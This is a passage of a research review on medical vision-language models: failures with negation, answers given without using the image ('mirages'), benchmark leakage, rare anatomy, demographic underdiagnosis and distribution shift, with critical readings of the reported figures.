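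$$\text{causal effect}=\frac{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{swapped}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{false}}}$$

If the similarity were 0.30 for the true caption, 0.25 for the false one and 0.28 after the swap, the swap would account for 0.02 of the 0.05 gap, an effect of 40%. Across 5,013 caption pairs, the effect was concentrated in the first four layers. Part of it may come from the word "severe", which the researchers added to keep the captions equally long, so the method doesn't completely isolate the effect of "no".

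They rescaled the average effects so that the strongest layer had a weight of 1 and the weakest 0, then multiplied each layer's training update by the square root of its weight. A layer with a weight of 0.25 therefore got half the normal update, and the weakest layer got none. They trained only small matrices added to the text encoder and kept the image encoder frozen.

The training data had almost a million image–text pairs built from MIMIC-CXR. Software made false statements by taking a true statement about a patient and changing the presence, location or severity of the finding. For a patient with a small left pneumothorax, the false statements might be "There is a large left pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax".

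After this training, CLIP's gap between positive and negated wording on MedNeg-Bench shrank from 15.4 to 2.8 percentage points. On a separate test, which usually gave five to seven candidate statements per X-ray, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 55.6%. BiomedCLIP improved less, from 46.5% to 52.7%. Even the best model still chose a wrong statement for about 44% of X-rays. A model can perform similarly on both wordings and still make many errors on each.

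Most of the gain seems to come from the data. When Abbasi and colleagues trained a model with Alhamoud and colleagues' method on the same subset of their medical examples, it reached 52.1%, compared with 54.3% for NAST, so choosing the layers added about two percentage points. The paper also reports a zero-shot AUC of 0.842 for ordinary CLIP on CheXpert, which needs checking because MedVLMBench reported 0.410. Different prompts and test images could explain some of that difference, but it is very large.

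The statements about location and severity make this one of the few tests of whether a medical encoder distinguishes left from right or mild from severe. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for each type of change, so a model could have improved mainly on presence and absence while still confusing the two lungs. The researchers also left out uncertain findings, so the results don't show how models handle phrases like "possible effusion", which may call for another scan instead of treatment.

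### Does a language model remove the problem?

A multimodal language model normally discards the contrastive text encoder and processes the question with its language model, which should remove much of the error from the text encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA did far better than CLIP models on their multiple-choice questions about photographs, although LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP. They suggest that its language model was trained on text with many negations. They did not repeat the test on medical images, and Abbasi and colleagues tested no generative models.

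Kim and Lee provide some indirect medical evidence. Their remedy is to train a model on multiple-choice questions in which it matches an image to one of several affirmative, negated and mixed statements, or a statement to one of several images. This raised CARZero's AUC for negated prompts from 0.429 to 0.836. When they froze both encoders and trained only the attention layers that combine image and text, the AUC still reached 0.781.

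Most of the improvement remained with the encoders frozen, so the frozen features must already have contained much of the information needed to process "no". Kim and Lee instead take the shortfall as a sign that the frozen encoders are not good enough. The attention layers receive features for every word as well as one embedding for the sentence, and a language model also works with individual words. The method did not transfer reliably. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, CARZero improved from 0.393 to 0.811, while MedKLIP and KAD stayed close to chance.

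A language model still depends on the image encoder to separate patients with a finding from those without it. Image encoders can often do this. In Kim and Lee's test, KAD ranked patients with an AUC of 0.788 using affirmative prompts, before any fine-tuning. When the image features are nearly the same, as in the look-alike pairs of MediConfusion, understanding the question perfectly would not help. Language models also have trouble with negation themselves, and Alhamoud and colleagues cite evidence that even strong multimodal models tend to answer "yes" too often.

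The text encoder also remains in use wherever software searches an archive by description. LLaVA cannot replace it there, because it would have to process every stored image together with the query. If a doctor searches for earlier cases with "consolidation but no effusion", the contrastive encoder still selects the cases, and a language model may then summarise the wrong patients' cases.

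## Does the answer depend on the image at all?

A multimodal language model can often answer a question about a scan without using the scan. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example from InternVL3-38B, an open general-purpose model. When asked which structure a "large hypodense mass" was growing from, the model answered "the pituitary gland" whether it was given the right image, an unrelated image, or a blank one.

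The question had already mentioned a large mass, and the language model had learned from text where such masses tend to grow. Researchers call such expectations language priors. Training does little to reduce reliance on them, because it rewards a correct answer whether the model got it from the image tokens or from the question. If most training questions about enlarged hearts are answered "yes", then "yes" is the best guess whenever the image tokens don't help.

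When a system can answer many questions from their wording alone, its overall score can hide a weak image encoder. Suppose the wording is enough to answer 70% of the questions in a benchmark correctly. A system that uses image features to answer half of the remaining questions scores 85%, and one that answers four fifths of them scores 94%. The scores are only nine points apart, but the first system fails on 50% of the questions that need the image and the second fails on 20%.

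### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A mirage is an answer that describes an image the model never received. The March 2026 study that introduced the term used 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. Models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, received them with no image attached and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged the replies. Any reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. *Hearsay* (2026), which builds on this work, reports mirage rates above 60% for frontier models.

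The models invented detailed findings. GPT-5 wrote a complete report of normal findings for a missing chest X-ray, while Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a missing brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 chose kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose heart muscle.

Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more common in nearly all of them. Mirages were rarer in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. But they returned in the apps when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. This could easily happen in practice if an upload fails and the software still reports an attached file.

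To find out what models invent when an image is missing, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types, including chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of moles. The answers were biased towards disease, including conditions that need urgent treatment. Asking for a diagnosis may suggest that something is wrong, so the bias could be weaker with a neutral question.

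Small changes in wording can determine whether a model diagnoses a missing image. *Hearsay* reports that Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of replies about a missing picture of a "skin mole", but always declined when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead. GPT-5.4 kept inventing diagnoses after this kind of change. The patient details in the prompt also shifted the diagnoses. For the prompts where these details mattered most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text acknowledging that the image was missing. Software that passes on only the diagnosis field would omit this warning.

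### High scores without images

The same team ran four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the first accuracy by the second:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 43.9% of the time without images and 65.5% with them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a mirage score of 67%. Because the score includes lucky guesses, a model that interpreted every image perfectly and guessed at random without images would still have a mirage score of 20% on this benchmark, and 50% on one with yes-or-no questions.

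The team states that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every combination of model and benchmark. Its counts from a later experiment contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. GPT-5.1 gained almost 22 points. The benchmarks therefore overstate how well these models interpret images, but the models do use images for some questions.

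The most extreme result came from a model that cannot process images. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and the radiologists. Training on questions written in the same way gave it an advantage over them, and it would be useless for a real patient. But it could only have done this well if the wording of the questions and answer options revealed many of the answers. The model is unlikely to have memorised the test before this training, since it came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

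Developers often check a benchmark by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when the image was simply left out, on all three benchmarks the team tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The team attributes this to hidden patterns that a model picks up when it behaves as if it has an image, but doesn't use when it has been told to guess. The instruction also asked the model to give reasons for its guess, which may have contributed to the drop. Either way, a check based on guessing can underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

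### Removing the questions that text can answer

B-Clean, the team's proposed filter, works on any existing benchmark. Each model first answers every question without the images. The filter removes any question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step also removes questions that a trained text-only model can answer.

The team applied the filter, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images.

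| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places on two of them, but they now differ by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so chance could explain both swaps.

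The filter removed about three quarters of the questions, which overstates how many are flawed. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The filter would remove those questions even if they all needed the image.

B-Clean also keeps exactly the questions that all three models got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on them, so GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA does not mean it interprets images worse than random guessing. For the same reason, the scores of 39% to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM are good evidence of image use. Each correct answer replaced a wrong one, and picking at random from the other four options would be right only 25% of the time.

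### Stable answers that ignore the image

Hospitals might prefer a model that gives the same answer however a doctor words the question. But a model can achieve this by ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore tested stability under rewording together with image reliance, meaning whether the answer changes when the image is removed. This gives four categories:

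- **Ideal:** the answer is stable under rewording and changes without the image.
- **Fragile:** the answer varies with the wording and changes without the image.
- **Dangerous:** the answer is stable under rewording and stays the same without the image.
- **Worst:** the answer varies with the wording, but removing the image has no effect on the answer to the original question.

They tested MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model based on LLaVA, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They also tested versions they had trained to answer reworded questions consistently, by adding small sets of trainable weights (LoRA) to some or all of the language model's layers. About half of the MIMIC-CXR answers were "yes", compared with 81% of the PadChest answers.

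| Model | Dataset | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR | 31 | 13 | 25 | 29 | 25.5% |
| MedGemma | PadChest | 80 | 412 | 78 | 291 | 9.1% |
| MedGemma, some layers trained | MIMIC-CXR | 21 | 13 | 57 | 7 | 58.2% |
| MedGemma, some layers trained | PadChest | 23 | 220 | 463 | 155 | 53.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained | MIMIC-CXR | 17 | 2 | 77 | 2 | 78.6% |
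| MedGemma, all layers trained | PadChest | 133 | 52 | 523 | 153 | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 3 | 13 | 51 | 11 | 65.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | PadChest | 0 | 5 | 721 | 6 | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | MIMIC-CXR | 17 | 8 | 44 | 9 | 56.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | PadChest | 219 | 38 | 327 | 148 | 44.7% |

Training MedGemma for consistency made its answers much more stable. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of questions with at least one changed answer fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the Dangerous share tripled. Training LLaVA-Rad, by contrast, reduced its Dangerous share on both datasets. Across the ten rows, the correlation between unstable answers and the Dangerous share was −0.89. This is partly due to the definitions, since an unstable answer can never be Dangerous.

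"Dangerous" is also too strong for some of these answers. Suppose a model interprets every PadChest X-ray perfectly and says "yes" whenever it has no image. Removing the image would leave 81% of its answers unchanged, and all of those answers would count as Dangerous if they were stable under rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%, so this model would be flagged despite interpreting every X-ray correctly. They acknowledge that their test gives only an upper limit on how much a model relies on text.

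Two further checks support the classification. Replacing the X-ray with one from another patient left 78–97% of Dangerous answers unchanged, compared with 26–77% of Ideal ones, and replacing it with a black image left 97–100% of Dangerous answers unchanged. Removing the image did shift LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but usually not enough to change its answer.

An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong, as were all 219 Ideal answers from the trained LLaVA-Rad on PadChest. Because these questions have only two answers, an answer that changes when the image is removed must be right in exactly one of the two conditions. The published figures therefore imply that the original MedGemma was right on about 98% of the PadChest questions without the X-ray and on 42% with it. Always answering "yes" would be right on only 81%, so either the wording also reveals most of the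 "no" answers, or something is wrong with the questions or labels.

Confidence scores do not help detect the problem either, because Dangerous answers had higher confidence on average than Fragile ones. A filter that rejects uncertain answers would therefore mostly remove answers that depend on the image.

### Unusual anatomy

A model's priors do the most harm when a patient differs from the textbook case. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) pairs 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys and hearts on the right side of the body, with 100 images of typical anatomy. As in MediConfusion, each question, such as how many kidneys the image shows, has a different correct answer for each image in a pair.

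Average accuracy across 25 models was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 did best on the rare images, with 43.9%, compared with 79.9% on the typical ones. Three medical students averaged 83.0% on the rare images and 91.2% on the typical ones, so the rare images were only slightly harder for them. The drops of 39–51% that the abstract reports for the three best models are relative, equal to 26 to 41 percentage points.

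Most wrong answers matched typical anatomy. The models counted two kidneys in 96% of the cases where the patient had a single fused one, and five fingers or toes in 74% of the cases with extra ones. Larger models did no better. Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% on rare anatomy with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. A warning about rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of the eight models and lowered it in the eighth. When "unsure" was an option, models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

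Mayer and colleagues then reversed the prior by telling each model that the image probably showed a particular unusual finding, and to answer differently only if the image clearly contradicted this. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on rare anatomy, where the suggestion was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on typical anatomy, where it was false. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy changed much less, rising from 41% to 50% on the rare images and falling from 67% to 57% on the typical ones. A wrong note in a patient's record could mislead a model in the same way as the false suggestion.

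The prior can also favour caution. In a small test on 70 of the images, the questions asked for a clinical decision, such as whether to call a second resuscitation team for a birth that might involve twins. GPT-5 usually chose the more cautious option, so it was right for 88.6% of the rare images but only 22.9% of the typical ones. Its average of about 56% is close to the 50% it would get by ignoring the images.

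### Rewarding answers that change with the image

If training rewards correct answers whether or not they come from the image, developers could add a reward for using the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* with CORAL, a version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training gave the model one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when a similar image replaced the original. The replacement was the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the original among those with a different recorded answer.

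The models answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks under several conditions, including with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with no image. The visual reliance score is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. The table also includes a version of the same base model that other developers had trained with rewards only for correct answers.

| Model | Real image | Shuffled image | No image | Same answer after shuffling |
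|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL's accuracy with real images was 6.7 points higher than the base model's, a statistically significant gain. Its visual reliance score was also higher, at 16.5 points compared with 12.8, but that difference could be due to chance. Other measures suggest that CORAL relies less on the image. It kept the same answer after shuffling more often than the base model did, which Zafar and colleagues call unfavourable. The advantage of a real image over no image was also smaller for CORAL, at 12.5 points compared with 22 for the base model.

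The researchers put more weight on a second significant result, a drop from 14% to 6% in what they call the visual hallucination rate. This is the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one. But their published scores imply that the opposite share, right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one, also fell, from about 27% to 22.5%. CORAL may simply change its answers less often when the image is shuffled.

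The choice of replacement images may explain some of this. Each image's recorded answer is for its own question, so a replacement with a different recorded answer may still have the same correct answer to the original question. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00 and could be the same picture with two questions. The half point also doesn't require the new answer to be right. A better reward would use pairs of images for which someone had checked that the same question has different answers. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training data, so the accuracy gain may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

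### Is the encoder or the language model at fault?

Removing the image can show that an answer does not depend on it, but not whether the encoder lost the relevant detail or the language model ignored it. Other experiments can help to separate the two faults:

| Experiment | Result | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the encoder's output | The probe succeeds but the full system fails | After the encoder |
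| Train the same probe on two encoders | It fails on the system's encoder and succeeds on the other | In the encoder |
| Train probes before and after the connecting layer | Accuracy drops after the layer | In the connecting layer |
| Freeze the encoder and retrain the language model | The errors disappear on new images | In the language model |

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, came closest to running the full set of probes. They attached small classifiers to every layer of 14 open medical models and tested them on breast ultrasound, CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays. The task was the same for every image in a collection, so the wording gave the probes no information about which patients were ill.

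Faults appeared at several stages. In some cases the encoder's features were already poor. The connecting layer usually made little difference. Inside the language model, probe accuracy sometimes fell sharply at the first layer and then recovered, sometimes stayed level, and sometimes declined steadily. The model's written answer was also often less accurate than a probe on its last layer, which means the model failed to use information it still had. Because the faults differ between models, a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

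Results from probes on the language model are harder to interpret when the questions vary. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained linear probes on the language model's internal state just before it answers, using up to 1,000 labelled questions. Gemma-4B's average accuracy on three Med-VQA benchmarks rose from 57% when it wrote its own answers to 79% with a probe. But that internal state combines the image with the question, and a probe can learn from its labelled examples which answers usually go with which questions. So only part of the 22-point gain may come from image information the model had not used. Training a second probe with the images removed would help measure that part.

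Retraining the language model gives more direct evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained only add-ons to the language model. The training data combined real images with blank and wrong ones, for which the correct response was to decline. Across ten base models, mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, so the image features must already have distinguished a blank image from a scan. Most of the remaining mirages were on scans of the right type that did not match the question. The differences there are finer, so the encoder could be part of the cause. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

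It is still unclear which part of the model fails on rare anatomy. Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each structure instead of stating a number, and counted the boxes. The count was right for 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of rare ones, so the error was not only in how the model stated the number. They also compared image embeddings from two open models. For nine of the ten most common questions, the most similar pair of one typical and one rare image was closer together than two typical images usually were. This is weak evidence against the encoder, because the closest of many pairs will often be closer than an average pair. Averaging the features of all patches may also have hidden small differences, such as an extra finger.

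*Mirage Probes* (2026) suggests that the language model can also fail in two ways. It may answer from the wording alone, or it may form internal features of an image that isn't there and answer from those. In two open models, a linear probe on the internal activations could detect mirages, while a simple classifier using only the words of the question could not. Filters such as B-Clean address the first problem by removing questions that give away their answers, but *Mirage Probes* argues that cleaning the text cannot fix the second. When the model has an image, nobody can directly observe whether an answer is a mirage, so the researchers inferred it by comparing answers with and without the image. Their probe therefore has the same uncertainty about answers that would be correct either way.

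## For which patients and hospitals does performance fall?

A model can match radiologists on average and still miss disease far more often in some patients than in others. Researchers usually measure this as underdiagnosis, which means labeling an ill patient as healthy. For a given disease, the underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the model labels as not having it. For the label "no finding", it is the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model labels "no finding". The gap between two groups is the difference between their rates, in percentage points.

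### Missed diagnoses by sex, age and race

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured these gaps for CheXzero on five collections totaling about 859,000 chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestXray14 come from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record patients' race.

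On 666 CheXpert test images, CheXzero again did about as well as three radiologists, or better, at detecting pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which includes the heart), with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for all three conditions, especially between white men and Black women. A second model, KAD, gave similar results.

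On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly gave the "no finding" label more often to women, to patients aged 18 to 40 and to Black patients, and the rate was higher still for Black women. Among women, the rates for those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. The group sizes in the paper add up to the whole dataset, so this analysis seems to include X-rays on which CheXzero had trained. But the pattern also appeared on CheXpert, ChestXray14 and VinDr, so it isn't limited to the training images.

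Yang and colleagues ran a broader test on PadChest, whose labels cover 174 findings. They kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 cases and on which CheXzero's AUC was at least 0.7. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of these findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

The result for sex is weaker than it looks. If a finding has 100 cases, half of them in women, and the model misses 30% of cases in both sexes, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points in either direction about 59% of the time. With 1,000 cases, this would happen about 8% of the time. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 cases.

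Chance is much less likely to explain 45 age gaps above 20 points, although some individual figures are uncertain. For tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes placed through the neck), the gap was 100 points, meaning CheXzero missed every case in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 cases across all ages, and only 9% of PadChest's X-rays are from patients aged 18 to 40.

The paper's measures of uncertainty don't help much here. For multiple nodules, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with 102 cases split evenly by sex, ordinary sampling error would be more than ten points either way. One *P* value in the comparison with radiologists is about 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably because the test compared 1,000 resampled versions of each gap. If so, the value mostly reflects the number of resamples. About 5% of CheXpert's X-rays are of Black patients. If the test set has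 the same mix, it contains about 36 X-rays of Black patients, including about 15 of Black women. Only those who have the disease count towards the underdiagnosis rate.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found a different pattern when comparing six models on three collections, including MIMIC-CXR and ChestXray14. Performance differed between age groups but was more equal across sex and race. All six models also did worse on collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain, which suggests that they partly relied on the drain.

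The age gap is therefore the best supported, while the gaps by sex and race seem to depend more on the model, the data and the measure. It is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because disease in a young patient may be milder or harder to see, and an X-ray of an 85-year-old will often show several abnormalities, any one of which rules out "no finding".

### One cut-off for everyone

If a disease is rarer in one group, that group's underdiagnosis rate can rise, but only indirectly, because the rate counts only ill patients. For example, if effusions are rare in young patients, an encoder can lower its training loss by matching young-looking X-rays with reports of clear lungs. This lowers the effusion score for young patients, including those who have an effusion.

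The number of ill patients in each group also influences the cut-off. Yang and colleagues used the cut-off that maximised Youden's *J*, the share of ill patients the model flags minus the share of healthy patients it flags. When developers calculate *J* for all patients together, the group with the most ill patients has the most influence on the share of ill patients flagged.

An invented example shows how much a single cut-off can matter. In group A, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill patients. In group B, every score is half a point lower. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.92.

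| Cut-off | Ill patients missed, A | Ill patients missed, B | Gap | False alarms, A | False alarms, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 2.3% | 0.6% |

For the same model, the gap ranges from about 4 to 19 points depending on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off narrows the gap, but at the lowest cut-off, half of the healthy patients in group A get a false alarm. A reported gap therefore means little without the cut-off and the false-alarm rate.

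Group B has more missed cases and fewer false alarms at every cut-off. Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more missed cases had fewer false alarms, both on MIMIC-CXR and on the other collections, so shifted scores probably explain part of the gaps they measured. A hospital could correct for a shift by setting a separate cut-off for each group, at 0.5 for group B and 1 for group A in this example. But it would need reliable demographic records and enough ill patients in every group to choose the cut-offs. Its doctors would also have to justify reading the same score differently because of a patient's race.

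Separate cut-offs would not be enough if the model ranked patients less well in one group. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, found signs of this in an earlier contrastive encoder trained on X-rays and disease labels, without text. They trained three classifiers on its embeddings, resampled the CheXpert test images to correct for differences between groups in race, age and disease frequency, and chose a cut-off that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

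Compared with each classifier's average, Youden's *J* was 6.8–7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. Unequal disease frequency in the test set cannot explain these differences, but unequal frequency in the training data could. AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also varied more between groups than it did for an ordinary network trained on CheXpert. That network had an advantage because its training data came from the same hospital as the test data. More than 700,000 of the encoder's roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India.

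Demographic groups can also differ in which diseases they have, so a model that is poor at detecting fractures will look unfair to whichever group has more fractures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for every group.

### Race in the embedding

Yang and colleagues also tested how much demographic information CheXzero's image features contain. They selected 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race, and trained linear probes on the frozen features. The probes identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83.

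Three radiologists who judged the same X-rays identified sex fairly well, age less well, and race only slightly better than chance. The comparison favours the model, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the radiologists had no practice at the task. Text prompts such as "The patient's race is Black" gave lower AUCs than the probes, but most were still above chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding might drive the missed diagnoses. But a probe can use information in an embedding that doesn't affect the zero-shot score, which depends only on **v** · (**t**₊ − **t**₋), the embedding's dot product with the difference between the two prompt embeddings.

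Suppose one entry of the embedding varies with fluid and another with race. Two patients with identical effusions have the values (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3), and the other entries don't affect the score. If the difference between the prompts is (0.04, 0), both patients get 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, both have an effusion score of 0.88, even though a probe could tell their races apart perfectly.

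Now suppose the difference between the prompts is (0.04, 0.02). The first patient gets 0.026 and the second 0.014, so their effusion scores are 0.93 and 0.80. A cut-off of 0.85 flags the first patient and misses the second. The embeddings have not changed, so the probe's accuracy is the same as before. A probe can show that an encoder contains information about race, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

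When scores differ by race, race itself may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues found that the groups in MIMIC-CXR differ significantly in how often they have each disease, and they suspect that medical devices in the image also contribute. Differences in scanners, patient positioning, or disease stage could also affect the scores. Researchers could get better evidence by removing the race-related part of the embedding and checking whether the missed diagnoses change, or by comparing patients who differ only in race.

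It is also unclear whether contrastive training widens these gaps. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a network trained on disease labels, which had almost the same AUC for "no finding" (0.84, compared with 0.85). CheXzero had smaller gaps on the MIMIC-CXR test set, but the network trained on labels generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

### Attempts to close the gaps

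The easiest remedy is to add the patient's sex or race to the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. It also makes the score depend explicitly on sex or race, which a hospital may not want.

Developers can instead try to remove demographic information during training. Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial method in *AdFair-CLIP*. Such methods generally train a second network to predict an attribute like race from the encoder's features, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. Yi and colleagues report that fairness and accuracy improved on chest X-rays.

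Other remedies change the contrastive training more directly. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. FairCLIP adds a penalty that grows as the embeddings of different groups become less alike. Its standard test set is 10,000 retinal images with reports for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease. A later version also filters out unreliable image–text pairs. It improved AUC, after a deduction for differences between groups, by up to 8.6%, but it handles only one attribute at a time.

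Another method in the review, CMAC-MMD, targets patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. It needs demographic labels during training but not when doctors use the model. The review reports that it reduced the gap in missed skin lesions by about 48%, but the review's summary table gives the same figure for a different measure, the range in which predictions are uncertain.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably make these models fairer. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that one model, GLoRIA, generally became fairer after fine-tuning, while the others became less fair. After full fine-tuning, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) differed between men and women by 12.6 points for one version of MedCLIP and by 2.5 points for GLoRIA.

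Mehda and colleagues say this experiment showed that the gaps persisted or widened under every kind of fine-tuning, but that overlooks GLoRIA. They infer that developers have to remove the bias during pretraining, though they call this a strong hypothesis rather than a settled result. Even if they are wrong, the bias is harder to fix when the encoder is frozen. Glocker and colleagues studied an encoder whose developers gave outsiders access to embeddings but not to the network's weights, so a hospital could train only the classifier on top.

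Mehda and colleagues cite a 2024 study, also led by Yuzhe Yang, which found that models relying on demographic shortcuts can look fair on familiar data but lose both accuracy and fairness on new populations. Removing a shortcut to improve fairness at the original hospital can also make the model perform worse in real use. A developer who reports smaller fairness gaps therefore needs to measure them again at hospitals that supplied no training data.

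### New hospitals and new questions

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients, the wording of their reports and how they label the same finding. The training data for chest X-ray models covers little of this variety. According to Mehda and colleagues, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR draw on a handful of American academic centres, and a 2025 audit found that the Global South's share of the major medical datasets was below 0.7%. An encoder trained mostly on English data can also give Spanish reports embeddings that are far from those of English reports with the same clinical meaning.

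In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) tested how such shifts affect answers to medical questions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med and the general-purpose LLaVA on part of a dataset, then tested them on a part that differed in one respect. On the SLAKE dataset, for example, the models were trained on CT and MRI slices and tested on X-rays. On OVQA, they were trained on images of hands, chests and heads and tested on questions about legs. The study included seven such tests across three datasets.

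Relative robustness is accuracy on the unfamiliar part divided by accuracy on the familiar part:

$$\text{relative robustness}=1-\frac{P_{\text{familiar}}-P_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{P_{\text{familiar}}}=\frac{P_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{P_{\text{familiar}}}$$

When the unfamiliar questions in SLAKE were about organ size, a topic missing from the training questions, relative robustness was 54% for questions with fixed options and 98% for open questions. At 54%, a model that answered 86% of familiar questions correctly would answer about 46% of unfamiliar ones correctly. On OVQA, relative robustness was higher for questions with fixed options (94%) than for open questions (63%). Kahl and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the new questions resembled ones from training.

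A good score on blurred or noisy images is weak evidence that a model will work at another hospital. Developers often test robustness with such images, which are easy to make, but on SLAKE, medium-strength corruption reduced performance less than the realistic shifts did. The type of shift generally mattered more than the fine-tuning method, and starting from the medical model gave no clear advantage over starting from LLaVA.

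The tests with different patients seem reassuring because accuracy didn't fall. Using questions about MIMIC-CXR images, the researchers trained on men and tested on women, trained on white patients and tested on other ethnic groups, and trained on patients over 60 and tested on those under 40. Relative robustness was above 100% in these tests.

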